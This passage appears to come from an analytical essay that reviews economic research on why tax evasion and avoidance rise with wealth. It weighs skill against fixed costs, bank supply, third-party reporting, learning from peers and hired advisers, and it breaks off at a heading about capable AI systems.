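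In a simple version of the model, the bank charges a fee $f$ per dollar it manages. Each client adds $\lambda$ to the probability of exposure, and an exposed bank pays a fine equal to a fraction $\phi$ of its assets. If it serves the $n$ richest households, whose combined deposits are $K(n)$, its expected profit is

$$K(n)\,(f - \lambda n \phi).$$

Suppose the fee is 1 percent of assets a year, each client adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure, and the fine is half of all assets. With ten clients who have $100 million each, the bank collects $10 million in fees and faces an expected fine of $0.5 million. Two more clients with $100 million each would bring in another $2 million in fees and add about $0.2 million to the expected fine. A hundred clients with $2 million each would bring in the same additional fees but add $6.1 million.

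The bank should therefore turn the hundred away, however clever they are. In practice, private banks court rich customers at invitation-only events and often require at least $10 million or $20 million in assets, so people with less can't buy the service at any price. In a plain-language summary of their work, Alstadsæter and colleagues put the usual minimum at $20 million or sometimes $50 million, and write that households below the top 0.1 percent don't have access to these services.

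That last claim goes further than their data support. Multiplying the participation rates in the HSBC files by the number of households in each wealth group gives about 58 evaders in the top 0.1 percent, the group with more than $9.1 million. This is 11 percent of the 520 households in the sample. The same calculation for the amnesties gives 9 percent. Roughly nine in ten identified evaders came from outside the top 0.1 percent because there are so many more households below that level, and many of these less wealthy people evidently found a bank that would take them as clients.

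The researchers suggest that many of the moderately wealthy evaders in the files are longstanding customers. Wealth was more evenly distributed in the 1950s and 1960s, so a bank had to accept more clients to manage the same amount of money. In the researchers' model, rising inequality leads banks to serve fewer and richer people. This is plausible and would explain why the moderately wealthy evaders tend to be old, but it is hard to test without knowing when each account was opened and whom the bank refused.

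HSBC's later history fits the theory better. The number of clients at its Swiss private bank fell by about two thirds between 2006 and 2014, while the average account grew from $3.7 million to $6.6 million. One would expect both changes if the bank dropped small clients as the risk of exposure increased. But Falciani's leak probably drove some clients away, and tax authorities were getting more information from other sources over the same period.

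The supply account must also explain why competitors didn't take the rejected clients. Alstadsæter and colleagues find that their main conclusions hold in a version of their model with competing banks. The Dutch evidence shows that access can be much wider in practice, at least where a neighbouring country offers accounts to people of moderate means.

### Why the amount hidden stays flat

In the Allingham and Sandmo model, a risk-averse person hides a larger share when detection is less likely. If richer evaders were better at avoiding detection, they should therefore have hidden a larger share of their wealth. In the HSBC files, the share hidden stayed roughly flat as wealth rose, which is evidence against richer evaders being more skilled, unless they were also less willing to risk a given proportion of what they owned.

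The fixed-cost model does better, at least for people far above the threshold. Everyone who pays the fee gets the same lower probability of detection, so people with the same attitude to proportional risks hide the same share of their income. However, the model predicts that users near the threshold will tend to hide larger shares than richer users. In the first example, the fee is worthwhile only for someone who hides more than $1 million. A person with an income of $2 million would have to hide over half of it, while a person with $20 million could benefit from hiding 6 percent.

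In the HSBC files, clients between the 95th and 99th percentiles hid 39 percent of their wealth, the same share as the top 0.01 percent, which does not fit this pattern. One could avoid the problem by assuming a fixed cost so low that almost nobody is near the threshold, but a cost that low would not explain why so few moderately rich people took part.

A minimum deposit has the same difficulty. If a bank requires $10 million, a household with $12 million must deposit 83 percent of its wealth, whereas one with $50 million need deposit only 20 percent. HSBC's Scandinavian accounts were mostly much smaller, averaging $1.8 million according to Alstadsæter and colleagues' 2017 draft. A flat amount fits the supply explanation more easily if banks choose clients by their total wealth or connections and then let them deposit as much as they like.

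In the Dutch amnesty, wealthier evaders had hidden a smaller share of their wealth, as we would expect if hiding money had a fixed cost or required a minimum deposit. The share could also have fallen because the richest evaders had less to gain or never came forward.

### Income that only the taxpayer reports

The original model appears to predict far more evasion than tax authorities find. Audit rates are well below 10 percent for most people, so on the numbers above nearly everyone should cheat. Sandmo suggests that people may overestimate the risk of detection, or feel guilty, which acts like an extra penalty. For many people, evasion is also practically impossible, because third-party reporting of wages puts $p$ close to 1.

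Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010, journal version 2011) tested this with the Danish tax authority in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, an experiment on about 42,800 taxpayers. The authority audited returns filed in 2007 by a randomly chosen half of them, without warning, and did not examine the other half's returns. A year later, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipient's group would be audited. A third set of employees received no letter.

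Auditors found that taxpayers evaded tax on 37 percent of the income that only they reported, but on 0.3 percent of the income that a third party also reported. Because third parties reported 95 percent of all income, the overall evasion rate was only 1.8 percent. The true gap between the two kinds of income may be wider, since self-reported income is harder for auditors to trace. Kleven and colleagues found that some other factors among age, gender, marital status, church membership and place of residence were correlated with evasion, but these mattered very little compared with whether people had self-reported income and how much.

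But the experiment did not assign people their type of income. Someone who wants to evade tax may choose self-employment for that reason, so part of the gap may reflect differences between people. The letters provide cleaner evidence on the risk of detection because they were assigned at random, which made the groups alike on average in ability, income and honesty. Employees who received a letter were more likely to correct their pre-filled returns upwards, and the effect was stronger when the letter said that an audit was certain. The earlier audits also led people to report more income the next year, and almost all of the increase was in self-reported income. Groups with the same average ability therefore evade less when they expect the authority to catch them.

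Higher marginal tax rates also increased evasion, but only modestly. What the Danish taxpayers in the study could hide seems to have mattered much more than the tax they would save on each hidden dollar.

Later Danish audits, which Alstadsæter and colleagues analysed, show how opportunity can produce a gradient by itself. Auditors found errors on 11.5 percent of all returns, but on more than 35 percent of those from the richest 0.5 percent of households. The error rate was about 60 percent for the self-employed and about 10 percent for wage earners and retirees, and it did not rise with wealth in either group. Close to half of the richest households had income from self-employment. If exactly half did, the expected rate would be

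$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 10 = 35 \text{ percent},$$

which is almost what the auditors found. The rise in errors therefore comes nearly entirely from the larger number of self-employed people at the top. Among the people who made errors, the share of income misreported was 10 to 20 percent and tended to fall with wealth.

Danish auditors did not find that richer people made detectable errors more often than poorer people with the same kind of work, though they might have missed income hidden by a self-employed millionaire. The opportunity created by a lack of third-party reporting explains much less about offshore evasion within the top 1 percent, because foreign banks reported on neither the $2 million household nor the $50 million one.

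### Predictions that separate these accounts from skill

If skill at getting around tax rules drives the gradient, people who evade should also make more use of lawful avoidance than others who are equally rich. The 2017 draft by Alstadsæter and colleagues shows why the comparison must be with equally rich people. Before they came forward, 9.3 percent of Norwegian amnesty users owned a holding company, compared with 0.6 percent of other Norwegians. They were also far more likely to benefit from the rule that capped the wealth tax. But they were less likely to use either method than people of similar wealth, income and age. The published study of the same amnesty found about equal use, so the evidence that evaders avoided less is shaky. Neither version found the extra avoidance that a general skill at getting around tax rules would produce.

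If concealment has a fixed cost, participation should change when its price changes, even if the people stay the same. If a cheaper method appears, the new users should come mainly from just below the old threshold. More routine audits should push people towards methods that those audits miss, and people for whom the fee was almost worth paying should respond most. If differences in skill were the only explanation, the response would not depend on the size of the fee.

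If evasion depends mainly on the supply of concealment, pressure on banks should reduce it even when nothing changes for their customers. Small clients should lose their accounts first, and households just below a bank's minimum should evade less than households just above it. Such pressure has been tried only to a limited extent. Eighty Swiss banks have admitted since 2009 that they helped Americans evade tax, but by 2019 the US government had managed to shut down only three relatively small ones. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy in 2014 and kept its US banking licence. A clear test would need records of both the people banks rejected and those they accepted.

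The opportunity account predicts that evasion on a type of income will fall among taxpayers of all abilities when third parties begin to report that income. It also predicts that someone who moves from a salaried job to self-employment will evade more, even without learning anything new about tax. A skill account instead predicts that the most able people will find another way to hide the income after reporting begins.

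These explanations can operate together, and some of them may partly reflect skill. An unusually knowledgeable person might spend $5,000 to set up an arrangement that costs everyone else $50,000, and so start concealing income at a tenth of the usual threshold.

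## Whether taxpayers' own knowledge and ability matter

If knowledge makes avoidance easier, well-informed people should avoid more tax than equally rich people who know less. Tax records don't measure knowledge, so researchers infer it from people's degrees, jobs, neighbours and colleagues. Their studies mostly concern lawful methods and people far below the top 0.01 percent, but they come closer to isolating the effect of skill than studies based on leaks or audits do.

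### Incentive, access and awareness in Sweden

Alstadsæter and Jacob (2017), in *Who participates in tax avoidance?*, argue that people use a legal method of lowering their tax only if the saving exceeds the cost (incentive), their job or business lets them use the method (access), and they know it exists (awareness). In the full draft, Alstadsæter and Jacob (2015) tested this on Swedish tax returns covering 7.2 million people aged 18 to 70. They linked these to the returns of the companies people owned, so they could see what each company did.

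This avoidance consists mainly of turning wages into dividends. In 2006 the top tax rate on wages was 67 percent, including the employer's social security contributions, while the total tax on profits paid out by a closely held company was 42 percent. A consultant in the top bracket could save about $2,450 a year by having $10,000 of her pay go to her own company. The company would cost her about $1,350 a year in accounting and a similar amount in one-time fees, and it would need $13,550 in starting capital.

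Alstadsæter and Jacob looked for three kinds of company that serve this purpose or a related one. Low-turnover companies receive small amounts of the owner's pay. Holding companies collect dividends from other firms. Shell companies have no turnover but accumulate an allowance that lets the owner take more low-taxed dividends later.

In an average year, only 0.64 percent of people owned any of the three. Many others had nothing to gain, but that only partly explains why so few did. In an earlier draft, Alstadsæter and Jacob (2013) calculated that about 17 percent of employees would benefit from turning wages into dividends, but fewer than 0.5 percent of taxpayers had a low-turnover company. Some of the 17 percent would have saved too little to cover the accounting bill, and most would have needed their employer's cooperation.

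The people who did set up low-turnover companies weren't obviously shrewd either. Compared with similar employees, their wages fell by about $2,100 a year and their capital income rose by about $2,500, but their total income showed no clear change. Even at the top tax rate, moving $2,100 would save only about $500 a year, less than the estimated cost of accounting. Some owners may have wanted the company for other reasons or planned to move more income later.

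### What happened when the saving grew

In 2006 Sweden cut the tax on dividends from closely held companies from 30 to 20 percent and raised the amount owners could take at this rate. According to the 2013 draft, this created two opportunities for avoidance that the tax authorities did not intend. About a third of the closely held companies founded in 2006 fitted one of the three types.

Alstadsæter and Jacob compared how strongly different groups responded to the reform. The table shows how much more the yearly chance of founding a company rose in each group than in its comparison group, as a percentage of the average chance before the reform.

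| Group | Condition it stands for | Low-turnover company | Holding company | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a high marginal tax rate | Incentive | 204 | 125 | 140 |
| Accountants and consultants | Access | 129 | 239 | 287 |
| Residents of municipalities where many people own such companies | Awareness | 16 | 21 | 55 |

These percentages are large because the starting point was so low. Before the reform, 0.06 percent of people founded a low-turnover company each year. A high tax rate added about 0.12 percentage points, so nearly everyone with a high tax rate still did not found one.

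Awareness has the smallest effects in the table, but this doesn't show that it matters least, because the factors aren't measured equally well. Living among people who own these companies is a weak indicator of what a resident knows. Accountants know more tax law than most people, so some of the effect that Alstadsæter and Jacob attribute to access probably comes from knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that information does spread locally. In municipalities where low-turnover companies were more common by one standard deviation (a measure of how much municipalities typically differ), residents who worked elsewhere were about 11 percent more likely to own one, and residents who also worked there were about 16 percent more likely. Commuters were also more likely to own one if such companies were common around their workplace. This is consistent with people hearing about the method from both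 neighbours and colleagues. The researchers controlled for the number of accountants in each place, which might otherwise have explained the pattern.

People's education indicates more directly what they know. When the study's coefficients are converted into odds, a business degree multiplied the odds of owning a low-turnover company by about 1.8, and a law degree by about 1.6. A computing degree made almost no difference, and people who had one were less likely than others to own a holding company. The comparison holds income, occupation and length of education fixed. It suggests that familiarity with business and tax counts for more than general technical ability, though people who choose business degrees may also be keener on saving tax. Having a father who owned a business raised the odds by about as much as a law or business degree.

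Education may affect evasion differently from avoidance. The 2013 draft contrasts its results with those of Kleven and colleagues in Denmark, where more educated people seemed to evade less. If they did, knowledge of the tax system leads people towards lawful methods, and it would be a mistake to treat avoidance and evasion as results of the same talent.

### Learning from colleagues in Ecuador

The Swedish study can't fully separate what people learn locally from what they were already like. *Information Frictions and Learning Dynamics* (Bohne and Nimczik, 2018) has a better way to separate them, because it follows Ecuadorian employees from one firm to another.

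In 2008 Ecuador began letting people deduct personal spending on housing, health, education, food and clothing, up to half of their income. In 2013 income tax started at $10,180, and only about the top tenth of formally employed people earned that much. Someone with an income of $15,000 could deduct $4,820 and owe no income tax. She would have to keep her receipts, but would have to submit them only if she claimed more than $5,090.

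Even so, 60 percent of the workers who could have reduced their tax to zero still paid some. About two thirds of them could have paid nothing without submitting any receipts.

Bohne and Nimczik measured avoidance by counting people whose taxable income clustered just below the tax threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. There were more than four times as many people near the threshold as one would otherwise expect. Income before deductions showed no such cluster, so people were adjusting their deductions rather than how much they worked. Bunching was slight among workers who had just entered the formal economy, and it grew for four or five years before levelling off.

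To find out where people learned this, the researchers examined 152,617 job changes. They ranked firms by how many of their employees bunched and followed workers who left firms in the middle fifth. Workers who moved to a firm in the top fifth became about 3 percentage points more likely to bunch than those who moved to another firm in the middle fifth. Those who moved to a firm in the bottom fifth did not become less likely to bunch.

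This asymmetry matters because Ecuadorian employers submit the tax forms. If the payroll office had filled in the deductions for everyone, we would expect workers to have lost the benefit when they moved to a firm that didn't help. They kept it, apparently because they remembered what to do.

Ambitious or financially astute workers might choose better-informed employers, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The result was similar for 23,988 job changes forced by a firm's closure, but these workers still had some choice of where to go next, so this only reduces the problem. Bohne and Nimczik also matched workers with similar earnings before and after the move and again found an effect of about 3 points.

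They then looked at who brought the knowledge into a firm. Hiring someone who had bunched in a previous job raised the chance of any bunching at the firm by about 9 percentage points, from an average of 43 percent. Most of this effect came from newcomers whose pay put them in the top tenth of their new firm. An accountant who had worked for a firm with bunchers raised the chance by about 5 points. Existing employees also became more likely to bunch, so the effect wasn't only the newcomers' own bunching.

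Once at least one employee had started bunching, the share of eligible employees who bunched stayed at around 30 percent, even as more people who knew about the deduction arrived. The other 70 percent either hadn't heard about the deduction or had heard and didn't bother to use it.

### Discovery and copying

These workers learned that a deduction exists and roughly how much to claim. This knowledge is useful, but it isn't skill at finding exploits, because the government wrote the deduction into law and a colleague explained how to use it.

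Family members can pass on methods in the same way. Annette Alstadsæter, Wojciech Kopczuk and Kjetil Telle studied a Norwegian tax shelter. Alstadsæter and Jacob cite that study as showing that information spreading informally within families affects who takes part. A person who sets up a holding company by copying a sister's may save as much tax as she does, even if they couldn't find the next gap in the law themselves.

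Alstadsæter and Jacob also report that several people who attended their seminars in Sweden said afterwards that they would adopt the methods described. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why it is hard to infer skill from avoidance. The talk didn't make the listeners any cleverer, yet their tax returns would look the same as those of someone who had worked out the method alone.

The 2006 reform is the closest these studies come to a case of discovery, because it created opportunities that nobody had planned and that somebody had to notice. Accountants and consultants responded more strongly than people in other jobs, which fits the idea that specialists notice such opportunities early. But they could also more easily arrange to be paid through a company, and the data don't show who worked out the method and who read about it. To test for discovery, a study would need to identify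 the first people to use the method, who had nobody to copy.

If most avoidance is copied, richer people could avoid more tax because they know more people who do. A business owner whose friends all have holding companies will hear about them sooner than a teacher will. She would then know more about avoidance than the teacher, but she would have learned it from the people around her.

### Low-income Americans who report the best possible income

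Some people with low incomes also respond precisely to tax rules. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a US payment to working people with low incomes. It rises with earnings up to a maximum, stays level and then falls, so a person with very low earnings can gain by reporting more income than she had. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2010 that self-employed Americans cluster at the income where the credit first reaches its maximum. Wage earners have much less room to adjust the income they report.

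Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Saez found in 2013 that the behaviour depends on where people live. According to Alstadsæter and Jacob, this result shows that differences in local knowledge partly explain differences in the credits people receive. Chetty and colleagues also followed people who moved. Bohne and Nimczik note that the self-employed Americans, like the Ecuadorian workers, learned in places where knowledge was common and kept what they had learned when they moved away.

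Formal instruction seems to work less well. Bohne and Nimczik cite another study by Chetty and Saez, in which teaching recipients about the credit's rules had little effect. Perhaps people trust a neighbour who has received the money more than an explanation of the schedule, or perhaps many of those taught couldn't adjust their wages.

These people are poor by American standards, yet some of them report almost exactly the best income for the credit. This suggests that exploiting tax rules doesn't require the resources or talents of the rich. It doesn't show that everyone is equally skilled, because that income is published, while allocating income inside a large partnership is much harder. But a simple exploit can spread widely among people with low incomes when they control what they report and know someone who has done it.

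### Cognitive ability among top earners

Skill includes reasoning ability as well as knowledge of particular rules. Richer people might reason better, which would help them understand complicated arrangements or invent new ones. This could explain the steep rise in offshore evasion within the top 1 percent only if ability also keeps rising within that group. Researchers can check this in the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men.

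In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that average cognitive ability in Sweden rose strongly with wages over most of the distribution but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. According to Hedrih (2023), in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, the study covered 59,387 men who had taken a cognitive ability test at 18 or 19, and it averaged their wages over 11 years. The test measured verbal comprehension, technical understanding, spatial intelligence and logical reasoning.

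Finnish data show the opposite pattern. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) found that the relation between earnings and ability steepens near the top among about 336,000 men. Men in the highest percentile of earnings had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who scored only 8 points above men at the 80th percentile of earnings. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later extended the comparison to Norway. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar results for the two countries, with the top percentile of earners scoring about one standard deviation above median earners.

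Tax avoidance might explain part of the disagreement. Terviö suggests that high earners may turn earnings into capital income, and that statistics in the two countries may treat this differently. If the most able Swedes pay themselves in dividends, they will rank lower by wages, and the remaining top earners will look less able. The Swedish companies described above pay their owners this way. But Finland's tax system offers similar incentives, and leaving out business income made little difference to Terviö's results, so he considers the disagreement unexplained.

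People at the very top get most of their income from wealth, so the link between ability and capital income is more relevant here than the link between ability and wages. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts capital income in Sweden almost three times as well as labour earnings. A substantial difference remained after they controlled for education, occupation, savings, inheritance and parental background. More able people also earned higher returns on their wealth.

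This is the best evidence here that ability could matter at the top, where wage data may miss it. Keuschnigg and colleagues' plateau therefore doesn't rule out that ability rises with wealth. However, the result has at least two interpretations. More able people may invest better, and so have more at stake when they decide whether to evade. Or they may be more inclined to relabel wages as dividends, so that some of their capital income comes from avoidance. The correlation alone therefore doesn't establish the skill premise.

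### How strong the effect of ability would have to be

A rough calculation shows how strongly ability would have to affect evasion to explain the Scandinavian gradient by itself. Suppose each standard deviation of ability multiplies the chance of evading by $r$, and the average ability of two wealth groups differs by $d$ standard deviations. If ability is equally spread out within both groups, the share of people who evade differs between them by a factor of $r^d$.

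In the Scandinavian amnesties, participation was about five times as high in the top 0.01 percent as in the lower half of the top 1 percent. In Finland and Norway, the whole distance from the median earner to the top percentile is about one standard deviation, so a difference of half a standard deviation within the top 1 percent would be generous. Then

$$r^{0.5} = 5, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 25.$$

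A man would have to be 25 times as likely to evade as an equally rich man who scored one standard deviation lower. For the HSBC files, where the participation ratio was 13, the figure would be 169. Both effects are far larger than that of a business degree in Sweden, which nearly doubled the odds of owning a low-turnover company, although owning such a company is a lawful method and a degree is a different measure of skill.

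Ability also varies considerably among people with similar earnings. In Terviö's data, the middle half of men in the top percentile spans about 0.9 standard deviations in ability. With $r = 25$, a man at the upper end of that range would be about 18 times as likely to evade as a man with similar earnings at the lower end. Sweden and Norway have tax records and test scores, so researchers could in principle look for such a difference among the amnesty users.

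The calculation assumes that a conscript's test score measures the relevant ability and that its effect is the same at every level. A rare talent for tax planning might not appear in the scores, and a few people with it could matter more than the average. Terviö found that scores on a personality test, which measures traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, rise with earnings much as cognitive scores do. Rich people may therefore differ in their willingness to take risks or bend rules as well as in their reasoning. But general reasoning ability would need an implausibly large effect to produce most of the rise within the top 1 percent, and if the Swedish plateau also holds for people ranked by wealth, it couldn't produce any of that rise.

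## Advisers, preparers and wealth managers

A rich household can hire someone who understands tax law, so clients' own test scores and degrees may reveal little about the skill behind their tax returns. But paid help is common at every income level. According to *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 57 percent of individual taxpayers used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024. Hired expertise can explain the gradient only if richer people have better advisers and better advisers make a large difference.

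### Italian accountants and their clients

*Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) matched the tax returns of about 4.7 million Italian sole proprietors for 2007 to 2013 with audit results. About 97 percent of them used an accountant, whose code on the return let the researchers identify taxpayers with the same accountant. The proprietors mostly owned small businesses and reported an average income of €18,640.

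The Italian Revenue Agency, which starts most audits, selects returns to audit using data in its tax registry. The researchers had the same data, so they could compare taxpayers who would have looked equally suspicious to the agency. Among these taxpayers, the agency's choice of whom to audit seems to have been close to random. The researchers left out audits by Italy's financial police, who also act on information they gather in the field.

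Clients of the same accountant evaded tax to similar degrees. When the share of income evaded by an accountant's other clients was one standard deviation higher, a taxpayer's own share was about 2.7 percentage points higher, which is 8 percent of the average share. To check whether local conditions explained this, the researchers randomly reassigned each taxpayer in the data 1,000 times to another accountant in the same province with clients in the same trade. The link was statistically significant in only 0.4 percent of the runs.

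People who want to evade may seek out accountants who tolerate it, or accountants may pass information between clients. Battaglini and colleagues tested for the first possibility, sorting, using 32,385 people whom the agency had audited before they changed accountants. Those who had evaded more tended to choose a new accountant whose existing clients also evaded more. The new accountant can't have caused the earlier evasion, so this points to sorting. The pattern also held for 6,533 people who had to switch because their accountant had closed.

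Careless accountants who make the same mistake for many clients could also explain the original link. The researchers reject this explanation because people who switch accountants end up with the same sort again. But that doesn't rule it out, since someone who once chose a cheap and careless accountant may well do so again.

To test for shared information, Battaglini and colleagues tracked each person's reported income over time. It rose by about 7.5 percent in the year after the person's own audit, and by about 1.5 percent in the year after an audit of another client of the same accountant. This second increase was larger when both clients were in the same trade. Audits of similar people in the same province who used other accountants had no effect, so the information seems to have spread through the accountant.

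Neither result is evidence of skill at evading. Sorting shows that people who are willing to evade find accountants who tolerate it, and Italian accountants aren't liable for their clients' evasion. The shared information made clients report more income on average. Accountants learn things about enforcement that a single client could not, and some may use this to help clients evade more safely, but the researchers didn't measure that effect.

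### Changing tax preparers in the United States

*The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization* (Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much tax American preparers save their clients. It uses almost a billion returns from 2011 to 2020, which identify about 1.27 million paid preparers.

They first calculated the tax each household would owe if all its income were wages and it claimed no deductions or credits. They then subtracted the tax it actually paid and divided by its income:

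$$\text{saving} = \frac{T_{\text{wages}} - T_{\text{paid}}}{\text{income}}.$$

If a household with an income of $200,000 would owe $40,000 on this basis but pays $24,000, its saving is 8 percentage points. The measure doesn't distinguish avoidance from evasion, and it includes savings that take no effort, such as the lower tax rate on long-term capital gains.

Clients of different preparers differ in many other ways, so the researchers relied on people who switched preparers or switched between using a preparer and doing their own taxes. They modelled each household's saving as the sum of a part that stays with the household, a part due to the preparer, and adjustments for income, year and state. If clients consistently save more after they join a preparer and less after they leave, the model attributes the difference to the preparer.

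This works only if people don't change preparers when their tax position is changing for other reasons. Savings were steady before the switch, and moves to better and worse preparers had roughly equal and opposite effects, which is reassuring. But someone might hire a better preparer because she has just bought a rental property, and the preparer's estimated effect could then include deductions that came with the property.

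Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, reduced this problem by using cases in which a company's preparer died or relocated. He found that only 37 percent of eligible firms claimed refunds for tax losses, and that sophisticated preparers made small firms more likely to claim them. Advice therefore affects who uses a relief, although Congress had written this one into law.

In the study of individuals, a preparer one standard deviation better than average lowered a client's effective tax rate by 0.5 percentage points, with reductions of 0.3 points in the lowest third of incomes, 0.5 in the middle third and 0.6 in the highest. A one-standard-deviation difference in the part of the rate that stays with the household regardless of preparer corresponded to a difference of 2.7 points. This part reflects the household's own knowledge, but also whether it owns a business, has a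 mortgage or lives off investments, so it can't be read as a measure of skill.

Richer people do use better preparers. According to Avivi and colleagues, the preparers of people at the 20th percentile of income lower their tax rate by about 0.15 points, compared with 0.65 points at the 99th percentile. Over roughly the same range, the total saving rises from about 7 points to 17. Better preparers therefore account for about

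$$\frac{0.65 - 0.15}{17 - 7} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percent of the increase.

The fee was the best predictor of how much a preparer saved clients, though it explained only a small part of the variation. Professional qualifications mattered even less. Certified accountants and lawyers cut their clients' tax rates further than other preparers did, but by less than 0.1 percentage points. Among taxpayers whose fees appear in the data, the fee took more than 60 percent of the saving for those with the lowest incomes and less than 20 percent for those with the highest, as one would expect if part of the cost of advice is fixed.

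The IRS more often audited clients whose preparers saved them more tax. These preparers may take more aggressive positions, or people who evade tax may seek them out, as in Italy. The preparers whom the top 1 percent hired were an exception. They saved their clients more tax and also lowered the chance of an audit by up to 0.3 percentage points. They may have been better at concealment, but they could equally have been better at paperwork.

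Some tax preparers seem to choose their methods with audits in mind. *Hundreds and thousands*, a study of Australian tax agents, found that certain agents obtained larger refunds by raising deductions and lowering reported income on items that are costly to audit. Their clients did not pay higher fees, so at least among ordinary taxpayers, a client does not have to be rich to get this kind of help.

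The American study provides little evidence about the very top. Within the top 0.5 percent, people without a paid preparer on their return had larger savings than people with one, and in the top 0.01 percent the difference was about 7 points. Avivi and colleagues suspect that these people are preparers themselves or get help in some other way, perhaps from their own staff. The person who signs a return may also have played no part in designing the trust or partnership behind it. The calculation also leaves out income that stays offshore or inside a company. The 5 percent figure therefore covers ordinary tax preparation, not all the advice that rich people buy.

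### What wealth managers do

Advice for the very rich often comes from wealth managers, who may be lawyers, accountants or bankers by training. The sociologist Brooke Harrington spent several years training as a wealth manager to gain access to the profession. She travelled to 18 countries and got to know 65 practitioners, according to The Nation's *Agents of Inequality*.

One of their main tools is the trust. A client hands assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner and manages them for people the client has named. If the arrangement holds up, the client no longer owns the assets, so tax authorities and creditors may be unable to reach them. *Brooke Harrington publishes a book on Capital without Borders*, from Copenhagen Business School, describes how managers combine trusts with shell companies and offshore banks while staying just within the letter of the law. The IMF (2016) reports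 in a review of the book that most practitioners do everything they can to avoid criminal acts. One of them called the work a "game of playing cat and mouse with tax authorities".

This is the clearest description in the tax literature of finding exploits as a skilled job. It comes from interviews with people who have reasons to present their work as both clever and legal. Nobody has measured how much tax a better wealth manager saves. Clients also want to escape things other than tax. In *Secrecy strategies*, Chang, Harrington and Rockmore (2025) compared elites from 65 countries and found that their methods of hiding assets depend partly on political conditions at home.

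### How concentrated the expertise is

Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Systems of Secrecy*, used ICIJ's database of offshore leaks to map who works for whom. They identified 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States, and 5,711 intermediaries, or about 14 clients per intermediary. The average client had ties to just over one intermediary. Most intermediaries had few clients, but a small number had very many.

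The researchers then deleted the best-connected intermediaries one at a time and measured how well the remaining clients were still linked through shared advisers. The Russian and Chinese networks fragmented after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong networks changed little. Six of 26 Russian oligarchs under sanctions used the same London firm, Markom Management, which had only 369 clients in the database.

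The researchers conclude that governments should impose sanctions on wealth managers as well as, or instead of, their clients. But their experiment assumes that a client who loses an adviser doesn't hire another. They rely on Harrington's fieldwork for evidence that replacing one would be difficult. Wealth managers subcontract the paperwork for trusts and companies to local firms, which are easy to replace because they mostly check signatures and pay registration fees. The managers themselves, whose work spans several legal systems, are much harder to replace.

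The concentration of clients also doesn't show that skill is concentrated. A firm can have thousands of recorded clients because it sells them all the same standard company, or because its own files leaked. Chang and colleagues suggest that clients attract other clients, since one rich person's choice of adviser signals to others that the adviser can be trusted. According to Harrington's fieldwork, oligarchs from countries like Russia usually find advisers through family and friends rather than by seeking out the most knowledgeable one. If so, the best-connected advisers may be the most discreet rather than the most skilled.

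### Inventing, selling and buying a scheme

Inventing a tax scheme takes exploit-finding skill in the strict sense. Selling it takes other abilities, such as finding clients, winning their trust and obtaining a legal opinion to reassure them. The buyer needs enough money at stake to justify the fee, an introduction to a seller, and a willingness to take the risk.

Researchers mostly observe the buyers of tax schemes. More than 26,000 people disclosed involvement in the American easement transactions, but a handful of inventors could have supplied them all. The number of users is therefore very weak evidence of how many people could have found the scheme, or of whether those people were rich.

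Sellers can also drive the spread of a scheme. Battaglini and colleagues cite John Braithwaite's interviews with tax professionals, which suggested that advisers had spread tax shelters in a "supply driven" way. If advisers take a scheme to the clients who can pay most for it, its use will rise steeply with wealth even if no client went looking for a way to avoid tax.

People may still need some ability to benefit from the advice they buy. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that gave some households access to an AI chatbot to help them appeal their property tax. Access raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4 to 50.5 percent, but the increase was smaller among less-advantaged households. The price of the advice can't explain this difference, but better-off households may have had more tax to recover, and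 they may also have been better at using the chatbot's advice.

### The household and its advisers as one actor

One could reply that it doesn't matter who has the skill. A company can be good at engineering even if its owner is not, and likewise a rich family and its tax lawyers are together better at finding exploits than a family that fills in its own return. On this view, the evidence about clients' education and test scores is irrelevant, and the skill premise could still be true.

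It is reasonable to treat a household and its advisers as one actor, but they don't always want the same thing. An adviser has a reputation to protect and other clients to think about. Chang and colleagues found that the firms serving the most sanctioned oligarchs tended to have fewer clients overall, and they suggest that large firms turn away clients who might damage their reputation. Banks choose their clients for similar reasons. A household's access to skilled help therefore depends partly on who is willing to work for it.

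A more serious difficulty is that money determines how skilled the combined actor is. A better adviser's extra fee, like the fixed cost of concealment, is worth paying only if the household has enough tax to save. The richer household therefore has the more skilled team, which lowers its tax rate. But it has that team because it has more at stake, and the strict definition of exploit-finding skill requires equal stakes.

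In practice, this matching is loose, and even people who could easily afford the best preparers often use others. Avivi and colleagues calculate that the top 1 percent's share of after-tax income would rise by 0.4 percentage points if everyone in the group had a preparer two standard deviations better than average, and would fall by only 0.15 points if none of them had a paid preparer.

Counting advisers as part of the household therefore supports only a weak version of the skill premise. Someone must be good at finding gaps in the rules, and rich people can more easily pay for that person's work. But when researchers compared the same clients under different advisers, the effect on the tax rate was about half a percentage point, far too small to produce the gradient. Wealth managers and private tax lawyers may matter much more, but no comparable study of them exists. Even if they do, rich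 households would lower their taxes through these advisers' skill, and would be the main beneficiaries because they have the money to hire them.

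## What the tax evidence predicts about more capable AI systems

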